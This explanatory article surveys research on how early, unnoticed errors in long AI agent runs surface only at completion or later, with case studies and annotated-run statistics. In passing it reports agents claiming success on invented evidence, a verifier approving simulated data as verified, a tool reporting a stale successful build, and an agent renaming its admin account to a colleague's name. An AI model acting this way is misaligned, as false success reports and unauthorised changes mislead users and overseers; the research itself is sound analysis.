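# Early errors in long AI agent tasks that surface only at completion or later

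## What it means for an error to start early and surface late

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, gets the result, and then chooses the next action. A long task takes dozens or hundreds of these turns, and all the later work can depend on a mistake made near the start, such as a wrong assumption about the task, a damaged file, or a faulty change to a database. Some of these mistakes produce an error message immediately, but when there is no visible sign, the agent keeps working and the mistake is discovered only when the work is finished or when somebody tries to use it weeks later.

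*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an early error showed no sign for about twenty steps. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program git. At step 2 it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it. The move failed and printed nothing. Changing folders also prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent assumed the move had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a git branch, again saw no output, and began laying out the site in its current folder, /app. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page there without one error message. At step 23 it tried to add the finished files to git and got an error saying that the folder was not a git repository.

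A step here is one turn of the loop, consisting of the model's reasoning, one action and the result that comes back. A run, which papers often call a trajectory, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The harness (or scaffold) is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and stores its state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together.

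The harness matters here because the model receives only the text the harness passes to it. Git normally prints an error when a branch command runs outside a repository, so one should have appeared at step 6 as well, but the published log shows none. That error would have warned the agent seventeen steps sooner.

### Three moments and two intervals

Zhao and colleagues mark three points in every failed run. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight over the whole run, determined the failure. It need not be the first thing that went wrong. Lock-in is the step after which the run shows no correct recovery. The first visible sign is the first step at which something observable shows that the run has gone wrong. In the website run, these points are at steps 2, 6 and 23.

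The fix window, during which the agent could still correct the error, runs from the decisive error at step 2 to lock-in at step 6, a span of 4 steps. The observability lag, during which the settled error stays hidden, runs from lock-in to the first visible sign at step 23, a span of 17 steps. The total gap of 21 steps is unusually wide even for this study, where the first sign typically comes about ten steps after the decisive error.

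The sign can also come before lock-in. If git had printed a warning at step 4, the sign would have come two steps before lock-in, giving a lag of −2, and the agent could still have fixed the error with little effort. A run can therefore fail even when a warning appears in time, if the agent doesn't act on it.

Lock-in here describes only the agent's course of action in this one attempt. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they did not see the agent recover from the error. Files in a wrong folder can usually be moved, and these probably could have been moved at step 10 or step 20.

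Identifying the decisive error has a similar weakness, because someone who already knows how the run ended picks the step from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the choice less subjective with a counterfactual test. An error is decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to fit, would turn failure into success. If several errors pass the test, the earliest counts. The test was still hard to apply. Three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, and each was unsure about between 15% and 30% of their labels.

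An experiment can replace part of that judgment. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuild the exact state of a failed coding run after a given step, let the same agent continue from there many times with its remaining budget of steps, and count the successes. The result estimates V(h_t), the probability of success given the history h up to step t. The drop at step t is

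Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. Their counterpart to lock-in is a point of no return: the first step from which the upper confidence bound on V stays at or below 0.15 for the rest of the run.

On a failed run, the drops in the agent's chance of success add up to the chance it started with, so several steps can share the responsibility. In an invented example, an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time. It misreads a file and its chance falls to 50%, then it edits the wrong function and its chance falls to 10%, and a final bad patch brings it to zero. The wrong edit accounts for two thirds of the loss, and the other two steps for a sixth each. Blaming such a failure on a single "decisive error" is a usable simplification.

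For the website run, the same test would mean putting the agent back at step 10, with the pages half written, and counting how often it notices where it is. If it noticed one time in three, step 10 would not lie beyond a point of no return in Shen and colleagues' sense, even though the actual run never recovered. The test only measures where this particular agent lost the task, and a more careful agent might not lose it at the same step.

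### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguished between faults, errors and failures long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which means that somebody has to decide what the cause was.

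In the website run, the fault was that a command could fail without a message and the agent did not check whether it had worked. The resulting error was that the session was in /app while the agent believed it was in the repository. The failure came at the end, when the repository contained no finished site. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent while it is present but undetected, so this one was latent from step 2 to step 23.

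Papers on agents mostly use "error" more broadly, for a wrong belief, decision or action as well as the wrong state that results, whether or not the task later fails. "Failure" keeps its narrower meaning of a final result that does not meet the task's requirements. In the older vocabulary, "silent failure" means a system that delivers nothing, but Zhao and colleagues apply it to the website run, where the agent kept working throughout.

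### Where an error comes to light

The website error surfaced late in the run, but before the agent had stopped. In another run from the same study, the agent finished without noticing its error. It had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared with particular access rules. Its first command used sudo, the program that grants administrator rights, and failed with the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the program is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, so it built the folder under its own home directory and set the access rules there. It then checked the rules and found them in order, but it was checking the wrong folder. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark used for both runs, tests only the final state of the machine, so the error surfaced only after the agent had finished.

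Other errors outlast the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The missing copy was obvious at the end of the run, but the renamed account was not, because the task had nothing to do with account names. The agent never changed the name back, and in a real company nobody would have noticed until someone next tried to write to Alex.

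When an error surfaces depends partly on who checks the work and what they check. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. If that message is false, someone who looks for the reservation in the airline's database will catch the error immediately, while someone who reads only the message will leave it for the traveller to discover.

### Errors that resemble it

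Most errors in a long run are not both early and hidden. Many are visible immediately, as when the agent mistypes a command, the shell rejects it, and the agent corrects it in the next step. If such an error did become decisive, its first sign would appear at the same step as the error itself. But a visible sign doesn't guarantee a correction. In the sudo run, the message appeared at step 1, and the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it.

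A late error can produce the same bad result as an early one, so a failure that shows up at the end is not by itself evidence that its cause lies near the beginning. For example, an agent may read the customer's request correctly, look up the right policy, and then cancel the wrong order in its second-to-last action. In the customer-service and coding failures that Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected in *TRAJDEBUG*, the critical error often falls in the middle of the run or later, because agents on those tasks spend many steps gathering information before they decide anything. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their command-line tasks, where the median decisive error came at step 7.

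Drift, or gradual change of goal, is harder to separate from an early error that surfaces late. Wang and colleagues define drift as divergence from an explicit reference such as a goal, a plan or a policy, and contrast it with contamination, in which later steps reuse a wrong piece of state. The website run was contamination, because the agent had the same correct goal at step 22 as at step 2 but held one false belief about where it was. A drifting agent may hold no false belief about its surroundings, and there may be no single step at which the drift began, so it is unclear where to place the first of the three marks. Drift and contamination can occur in the same run.

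Deliberate concealment differs from an unnoticed error because the agent knows something is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from mistakes and bad decisions. The website error was a mistake, because the agent hadn't noticed it and so wasn't hiding it. The distinction is less clear later in some runs. Agents that could not recover sometimes claimed success on invented evidence, which hid a failure that already had another cause. Zhao and colleagues found that this mostly began at or after lock-in.

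### Two hard cases

Suppose the website agent had made the same mistake at step 2 but, for an unrelated reason, had typed the repository's full address at step 5 and reached the right place. The false belief at step 2 would still be an error, but not a decisive one, because nothing failed. Avižienis and colleagues note that an error may do no harm, either because a later operation overwrites it first or because the system never needs the part of its state that contains it.

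Such errors are common even in runs that fail for other reasons. Qi and colleagues marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, more than seven per run, including one critical error in each. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 61.9%. Another 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% remained but had no effect, as when an agent counted four search results as two and no later decision used the number. The accidental rescue at step 5 doesn't fit this scheme well, because Qi and colleagues count an error as resolved only if the agent explicitly returns to it and corrects it. They would classify a lucky escape as an unresolved error that had no effect.

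The counterfactual rule of Zhang and colleagues can also misidentify the decisive error here. Suppose the agent is rescued at step 5 and then ruins the site at step 20 for a different reason. If "adjusting the later actions" means making all of them correct, then correcting step 2 yields a success, and the rule identifies that harmless early error as decisive. The rule gives the intended answer only if the adjustment leaves the unrelated mistake at step 20 in place, so whoever applies it has to judge which mistakes are unrelated. Restarting the agent from different steps and comparing its chances of success handles the case better. If the agent nearly always finds its way back to the right folder, its chance of success hardly drops at step 2. If the rescue was luck, the chance drops at step 2 and rises again at step 5.

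The other hard case is a choice that made sense when the agent made it. The website run comes close, because a change of folder that prints no output has normally succeeded. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognize a deliberate, well-meant decision as a fault only after the failure has happened. An annotator who has read to the end of a log also judges the agent's choice already knowing about the failure.

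Wang and colleagues distinguish faults of specification from faults of decision by what the agent could have known. A fault is one of specification if the brief was defective from the start and the agent had no way to tell, and one of decision if the agent had adequate information and still chose wrongly. Anthropic's guide gives an example of a defective brief from an audit of Terminal-Bench, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular place. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails the test even if it understood the task as written.

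It seems best to call a belief or action an error if it was wrong, whether or not the agent was to blame. The website agent's belief was natural, but it was an error because it was false. Whether the agent should have avoided it depends on whether it could have checked at the time. It could have checked at step 2 with a single command that prints the name of the current folder. For the script, the agent could only have checked by asking the person who set the task.

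## How an unnoticed error is carried from step to step

A language model retains nothing from one step to the next. At each step, it works only from the context, the text the harness sends it, which contains the task and the agent's earlier reasoning, commands and results. A mistake at step 2 can therefore affect step 20 only if it remains in the context or in something else the agent later reads or uses.

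### Where the error sits between steps

After an agent mistakenly writes that it is working inside the repository, the model rereads that statement at every later step, alongside true statements that look just like it. A plan has more influence than a passing remark because the agent consults the plan to decide what to do next. When the context grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which may keep the agent's conclusion but omit the command output that contradicted it.

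Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, and recorded which kind of state the original mistake corrupted first. In 71 runs it was task and knowledge state, which covers goals, plans, evidence, summaries and an agent's own memory. In 11 it was messages and other records that agents share, in 10 the interface to tools, and in only 2 the files, databases and services the agents worked on. Few of the errors that began in task and knowledge state stayed confined to it.

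An error saved to a file remains after the agent's context is gone. If an agent writes a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, anyone who opens it, including the same agent fifty steps later, sees the figure without the reasoning behind it. A faulty database migration likewise passes errors to every program that reads the database, and a document that an agent edits many times can pick up new damage with each edit. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary integrity checks don't catch these errors, because they confirm only that a stored item is intact, not that it is correct.

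Some harnesses also have a long-term memory, which stores notes and loads them into the context of later runs. A wrong note can then affect tasks unrelated to the run that produced it. In a Hacker News thread reproduced on the site frontpage, one user described asking Anthropic's Claude, after a mistake, to write in its instructions file what had happened and how to avoid it. The user found Claude less predictable as these notes piled up. This is one person's impression, but wrong diagnoses in the file could have this effect, because Claude would read them as instructions in later runs.

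An agent can't fix an error by itself once the error has spread to messages and outside systems. The agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" left mistakes in the company's user directory, in a colleague's chat and in its own context, which included the false belief that Alex had received its question. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside it. Clearing its context would have removed the false belief but not the mistakes in the directory and the chat.

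### Correct steps from a false belief

In the run that began with the message "sudo: not found", the agent wrongly believed that it lacked permission to create /srv/shared, and this misdirected nearly all its later work. Zhao and colleagues print most of the steps from the run, which used one of Google's Gemini models. At step 2 the agent joined two commands with "&&", which makes the shell run the second only if the first succeeds. The first command created /srv/shared without sudo. The second used sudo to add a user group and produced the same message.

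That message could appear only if the first command had worked, so from step 2 on the folder existed in the right place. But the agent thought the whole line had been refused. At step 3 it concluded that it could not create /srv/shared and switched to /tmp/srv/shared, again with a sudo command attached. It got the same message and at step 4 decided it was blocked in /tmp too. From step 5 to step 10 it built the folder under its home directory, set the group and owner, and applied the access rules.

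All of this is sensible given the agent's belief. Someone who cannot write to /srv might well try /tmp, and someone who cannot write to either might use the home directory. The access rules were also valid. A reviewer who checked only whether each step from 5 onward followed from the agent's stated situation would have found nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the usual course of a false premise, in which the later reasoning stays consistent with itself while the work moves further from the task. False premises were the most common trigger of decisive errors in their data, at 30.7%.

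The belief was also easy to refute. The final check listed the folder as root/srv/shared, which means the agent's home directory was /root, the home of the administrator account. The agent was almost certainly the administrator all along and didn't need sudo. At step 2 it could have found this out with "whoami", which prints the name of the current account. Listing /srv would also have worked, since the new folder was there.

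### Files moved to a folder that may never have existed

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, was wrong about the result of an action, and the user lost his files. The user, Anuraag Gupta, described himself as a curious product manager and not a developer, according to the Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He was trying out the agent and asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into another folder, "anuraag_xyz project".

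Gupta's post has since disappeared, but Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the sequence from the transcript. The agent first tried to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files to the new address. It listed the old folder, saw no files, and declared this stage complete. Gupta saw that everything was gone and asked the agent to reverse the move, but the agent could not find the files.

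The listing looks like a check on the move, and it did rule out that the files had stayed where they were. It could not separate files that had arrived from files that had vanished, because the old folder would be empty in both cases. An observation O shifts the odds between those two possibilities by the ratio

P(O | files arrived) / P(O | files lost).

An empty source folder was about as likely if the files had been lost as if they were safe, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and the listing gave the agent no reason to believe that the files were safe. Checking the new folder would have given strong evidence either way, because the ratio would have been very large if the files were there and close to zero if they were not.

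It is still unclear how the files disappeared. According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when told to move it into a folder that doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats this explanation, in which one file survives. But Gupta had also said that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

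Several people in the thread on frontpage disputed that the files were overwritten. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another that Windows creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one item under the new name, but the command output showed none. The failure of the first command is also partly an inference, because the agent wrote afterwards only that it had "likely failed silently".

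Whichever version is right, checking for the new folder before moving anything would have taken one step. If the folder was missing, the agent could have found out before losing any files. But it may not have been able to check, because it told Gupta that its environment prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be next to that one. In that case, the agent had a reason to stop, because it was moving files to a place it could not inspect.

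### From one agent to the next

In a multi-agent system, agents also pass the wrong belief to each other in messages. Most of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced come from two such systems answering questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles.

Wang and colleagues counted a hop each time a run reused the wrong state. The median run had 5 hops between the original mistake and the failure appearing, with a range from 2 to 8. The error stayed within one kind of state in 10 runs, passed through two kinds in 42, and passed through three or more in 43. Typically, an agent formed a belief and sent it in a message to a second agent, which acted on it by using a tool or working on a file.

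In an invented example with five hops, an orchestrator has to find out who designed a museum. It misreads a page about a different museum and writes on its fact sheet that the building opened in 1962. It plans a search of 1962 newspapers (hop 1) and asks the web surfer for the 1962 report of the opening (hop 2). The web surfer searches that year (hop 3), finds an article about the other museum, and sends back the architect's name (hop 4). The orchestrator gives that name as its answer (hop 5). The web surfer followed its instruction, but it never saw the misread page, and nothing in the instruction marked "1962" as doubtful.

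Correcting the fact sheet after hop 2 would not be enough to fix this run, because the web surfer would still be working from the old message. Somebody would also have to know which agents had received the date and what they had done with it.

Sometimes the error begins in the message that passes the task from one agent to others. In 10 of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents never received the real question and could fail even if they reasoned well.

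The type of mistake may affect how many steps pass before it causes a visible failure. In the question-answering runs, the median was 5 steps for a fabricated fact, 6 for a wrong decision and 8.5 for a misread observation. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns but carry a misreading through more steps. There were only ten misreadings, so the difference could easily be chance.

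The hop counts are also somewhat uncertain. A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for how well human annotators would agree. Deciding where one hop ends and the next begins takes judgment, so the median of 5 could shift with a different annotator. The broader result, that the error crossed from one kind of state to another in 85 of the 95 runs, seems safer to rely on. In 92 runs no action touched a shared or third-party system, so the sample contains almost no evidence about errors that agents could leave in such systems, for example by sending emails or changing customer records.

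### What keeps the error hidden

When a command prints nothing, as in the website run, an agent can still check its exit status, a number that is 0 on success. That check probably would not have helped in this run. The agent's command searched for a repository and then moved to the folder containing it. When such a search finds nothing, the standard tool for extracting the folder name returns ".", meaning the current folder, so the move succeeds without changing folders. Printing the current folder's name would have exposed the mistake.

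A failed attempt to create a folder normally returns a nonzero status, as one commenter on the Gemini incident noted, but the agent can use that status only if the harness passes it on. Another commenter in the frontpage thread had seen coding tools that didn't report a failed terminal command to the model, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless. In either case, the agent has to check whether the new folder exists.

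An agent can notice a sign of an error and still leave it out of its conclusion. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, a verifier (an agent or tool that checks the others' work) noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Anyone who read only the conclusion would have thought the distances were real. In 19 of the 95 runs, an agent acknowledged evidence against the error and carried on unchanged. In another 14, an agent expressed uncertainty, for example with "please verify", and nobody acted on it. Measuring one of the gym distances on a real map would have shown whether it was correct. Reading the verifier's notes alongside its conclusion would at least have shown that nobody had measured the distances.

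A check can miss an error when it relies on the same assumption as the work. In the sudo run, the final check used the same wrong location as the work. If the agent had copied the path from the task and run the same command on /srv/shared, it would have found a folder without the required rules. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs. Some verifiers approved a fabricated fact, and others repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs. In 6 of the 44 runs, the fault began with a corrupted handoff, so a verifier could approve a good solution to the wrong task. Comparing the answer with the user's original request would expose a bad handoff, but the verifier would have to check the source to catch a fabricated fact.

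In some of the runs, an agent passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real value, either YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY or a path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. From then on, the agent's context contained a record of a successful lookup that had never happened. Searching the arguments for obvious placeholders would catch both cases. A more general test is to call the tool again with a value that is certainly invalid. If it still reports success, its first report is not evidence that the lookup worked.

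A true result can also mislead an agent if the work has changed since the check was run. A user's report on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a command that Google's coding tool Antigravity ran to edit many files at once. The command opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file, so it had nothing to edit and wrote almost nothing back. About 54 files were affected, and many ended up containing a single newline character. Antigravity had reported a successful build, but that build had run before the edit. Rebuilding the project afterwards would almost certainly have failed, and git's list of changes showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines.

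## What annotated agent runs show about timing and recovery

The website run and the sudo run are single cases, so they can't show how common such errors are or how often agents recover from them. Measuring this requires reading hundreds of logs to the end and marking the step where each run went wrong. Three research groups published such studies in 2026. Their results agree on some points, but each group defined the start of a failure differently, and two of the groups used many of the same runs.

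### The runs and who labelled them

Zhao and colleagues studied agent runs on Terminal-Bench, where an agent solves tasks by typing commands on a Linux machine. They paired seven models with three harnesses, for 21 combinations, and kept 89 tasks with a nearly complete set of runs. Of the 1,794 runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run in full and decided the final labels.

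Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, gathered 2,518 agent runs, of which 1,851 were on Terminal-Bench, 565 involved fixing reported problems in real software projects, and 102 involved analysing biological data. They label the Terminal-Bench runs "computer use" in their results, though the agents only typed commands. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. A language model then sorted the mistakes by type and judged whether the agent had noticed its first one.

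The third group, Wang and colleagues, used Claude to annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs, and the hop counts above come from those runs. Human labels already existed for 88 of them, which came from Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues had labelled by hand. Wang and colleagues used those labels only afterwards, for comparison.

The first two studies both drew on a large collection of runs by five models from 2025, which Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) released in *CodeTracer*. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their runs from it, and two *CodeTracer* authors also worked on their study. Rahman and colleagues took their terminal and software runs from it and one other collection. When the two studies agree about terminal tasks, they are partly describing the same runs.

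### How early the errors come

In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The mean for the decisive error was nearly step 12, so a minority of these errors came much later.

Rahman and colleagues also found that the median first mistake in failed terminal runs came at step 7. Because of the overlap, this is better evidence that two teams of annotators can read a log similarly than that agents in general go wrong at step 7. In failed software runs, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median run length was 23 steps. In the few failed science runs, the median first mistake came between steps 2 and 3.

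Wang and colleagues measured the error's position as a fraction of the run and found a median of 0.18. However, two thirds of the Who&When runs in their sample come from a system with a median run length of 9 steps. In a 9-step run, 0.18 falls in the second step.

Longer runs on other tasks look different. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, had people label 1,140 failed runs from five benchmarks, with an average length of 156 recorded steps. The error they traced each failure to had a median of 48 steps after it, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed. With a median run of 145 steps, these errors probably tend to fall past the middle, like many of those that Qi and colleagues collected. So "early" describes terminal tasks fairly well but is not a general rule. A late error can still have a great deal of work after it, and 48 steps is more than a typical failed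 run in Zhao and colleagues' data contains. (The logs don't all divide work into steps in the same way, so this comparison is rough.)

### Why the median fix window is only one step

The median decisive error and the median lock-in lie five steps apart, yet Zhao and colleagues report a median fix window of one step. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Five invented runs reproduce all three numbers:

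| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 3 | step 5 | 2 |
| B | step 6 | step 16 | 10 |
| C | step 7 | step 8 | 1 |
| D | step 12 | step 12 | 0 |
| E | step 20 | step 20 | 0 |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 |

The median error and median window come from run C, but the median lock-in comes from run D, so the median window need not equal the median lock-in minus the median error. With means, the subtraction does work, since the mean lock-in of 12.2 minus the mean error of 9.6 gives the mean window of 2.6.

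In the real data, about 39% of decisive errors became unrecoverable at the step where they occurred. The other 60.9% left at least one step for a correction, and 43.9% of all the errors left three or more. The typical error therefore left only one or two steps, though 239 runs, a fifth of the failures, stayed recoverable for more than ten.

The same caution applies to the delay of about ten steps before the first visible sign. Zhao and colleagues compared the median step of the first sign (16) with the median step of the error (7), so the typical delay within one run may be shorter or longer. The figure also covers only runs in which a sign appeared.

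A window of zero doesn't mean that the damage was beyond repair, only that the agent never went back to correct it.

### Three definitions of the starting error

Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's prices in euros. At step 3 it installs the wrong version of a program, although the instructions name the right one, and at step 5 it fixes this. At step 6 it writes in its plan that the prices are in dollars, although the column heading it has just read has a euro sign. At step 12 it converts the prices from dollars to euros and overwrites the file, so the total is wrong.

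Rahman and colleagues would probably mark step 3, because they look for the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, whether or not the agent later repaired it. Wang and colleagues would mark step 6, because they look for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. Zhao and colleagues look for the error that determined the failure, so their annotators would have to choose between the plan at step 6 and the overwriting at step 12.

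| Study | What counts as the start | Hindsight | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The error that determined the failure | Yes | Step 7 |
| Rahman and colleagues | The earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence at the time | Meant to exclude it | Failed terminal runs: step 7; software: step 14 |
| Wang and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | Yes | 0.18 of the run |

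If the column had no currency sign and nothing else had indicated the currency, the plan at step 6 might have been a reasonable guess. It would then not count as a mistake under Rahman and colleagues' rule, while Wang and colleagues could still record it as the origin. But Rahman and colleagues' rule still involves some hindsight, because it also requires that the mistake lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. An annotator can hardly judge that without knowing what came later. Taken literally, this requirement would also make recovery impossible, yet agents solved the task in 343 runs with a labelled mistake, so the annotators must have applied it loosely.

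Wang and colleagues' comparison with the human labels in Who&When shows how much the choice of step depends on the definition used. Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The origin that Wang and colleagues identified was the same step in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 runs it was earlier, by a median of 3 steps, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. In the other 11 it was later. In most of these, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it and a different error caused the failure.

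### What the errors were

Zhao and colleagues found that in 57.9% of failed runs, the decisive error occurred because the agent ignored, forgot or misread necessary information that was available to it. In 32.8% the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, and in 9.4% the cause was mainly in the environment. The most common single cause was false premises (30.7%), followed by gaps in knowledge (24.0%) and neglected requirements (14.9%). Across the 21 combinations of model and harness, the share of failures from misused information ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2.

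Rahman and colleagues' results suggest why it helps to look at first mistakes separately. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and edits to the wrong file, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first ones. Reasoning and planning faults made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Many of the bad commands followed from an earlier wrong belief or plan, so counting every mistake would make issuing correct commands look like agents' main difficulty.

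In the question-answering agent teams that Wang and colleagues studied, 42% of failures began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, 26% when it invented a fact or result, and 11% when it misread or dropped an observation. In all three studies, a large share of failures stemmed from what agents believed or decided, though the categories differ too much to compare the percentages.

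The 30.7% figure for false premises is a share of failures, not the chance that an unverified assumption will ruin a run. Zhao and colleagues define a false premise as acting on an unverified assumption, and agents surely do that in successful runs too, when the assumption happens to be true. Estimating that chance would require counting those harmless cases as well.

The mix of causes may also change with task length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. Planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main causes of failure as the tasks got longer. The researchers sorted failures by type but not by step, so their results don't show whether the errors also moved earlier or later.

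### How often agents recovered

Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so making an error did not by itself distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Those recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts.

Error messages and similar signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). The agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of successful runs but in only 37% of failed runs. Some of this gap probably arises because agents in successful runs had more opportunity to respond. The count for failed runs stops at lock-in, which often came at the same step as the decisive error, while successful runs have no lock-in and can be counted in full. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that responding to signals saves a run.

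After lock-in, agents gave up quickly in only 18% of the failed runs. In 24%, they mostly tried to repair the wrong problem. These runs typically went on for another 21 steps and account for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In 28% of the failed runs, agents mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome, and in 15% they kept repeating an approach that had already failed.

Rahman and colleagues followed 1,122 runs from their first mistake onward. The agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of these runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When agents did notice the mistake, they were usually reacting to an error message. Without one, they caught it in about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover, doesn't notice the mistake and carries on regardless, but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of these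 runs.

In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the system responded to a problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same belief. The study's design helps explain this result. It included only failed runs and defined the origin as a fault whose consequences reached the failure, so a fault that agents had fully repaired could not have qualified.

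### Why software agents did so much better

The 69.5% combines software agents, which still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, with terminal agents, which did so only 19% of the time. About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were terminal runs, so the combined figure mostly reflects them. Weighting the two groups equally would lower it to about 55%.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project usually comes with tests that an agent can run as it works. If an agent edits the wrong function and runs the tests, it may get an error that identifies the broken line. It can then repair the line without recognizing that its original reasoning was wrong, and confirm the repair with a passing test. This fits the finding that software agents' own reasoning missed 76% of their first mistakes. Terminal tasks often have no such test. In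 the sudo run, nothing on the machine reported that the access rules were on the wrong folder.

Within each group, agents that noticed a mistake solved the task about as often as those that didn't. Software agents solved it in 76% of runs either way. That is above the overall 72%, so the comparison must leave out some runs. Terminal agents solved it in 18% of runs when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Pooling the two groups makes noticing appear harmful, because terminal agents noticed more often and recovered less often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

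These results suggest that recognizing a mistake isn't enough to fix it. They don't directly show the role of feedback, because nobody removed the software agents' tests or gave the terminal agents equally good ones.

Another explanation is that the software mistakes were less serious. By Rahman and colleagues' counts, software runs succeeded 72% of the time with a labelled first mistake and about 76% without one, while terminal runs succeeded 19% of the time with one and about 50% without. The paper doesn't print this comparison. Good tests could explain the small gap in software by helping agents recover from serious errors, but so could a large number of minor errors that never endangered the task. Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and on differences between fields "directional" because they rest on smaller samples.

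### Failures with no single turning point

Rahman and colleagues' annotators found no first mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. The share was 50% for software tasks, 43% for terminal tasks and 28% for science tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions.

The 43% could include some early, hidden errors as well as failures that really had no single cause. Under the annotation rule, a decision that was reasonable on the available evidence is not a mistake, even if it was wrong and ruined the run. The website agent's belief that it had entered the repository may have been such a decision. An annotator applying the rule strictly might have passed over step 2 and perhaps found no mistake in the whole run.

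Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in all 1,184 failed runs, so their data can't show how often a failed run has no decisive error. Wang and colleagues also recorded one main chain of events per run, but they allowed for a second. In 34 of their 95 runs, a second, independent fault also led to the failure, so correcting the first might not have saved the run. In 8 of those 34, the second fault seems to have been in the harness.

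Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, though a figure caption gives 83.5%. "Correct" means only that the last step was sound in itself, as when an agent saves its finished work in the requested place. A warning may well have appeared earlier. Runs without a turning point also affect the percentage, because under Rahman and colleagues' definition a failed run with no labelled mistake automatically counts as ending on a correct step. The figure still shows that the last step of a log is a poor guide to whether the task succeeded.

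### Fabricated success

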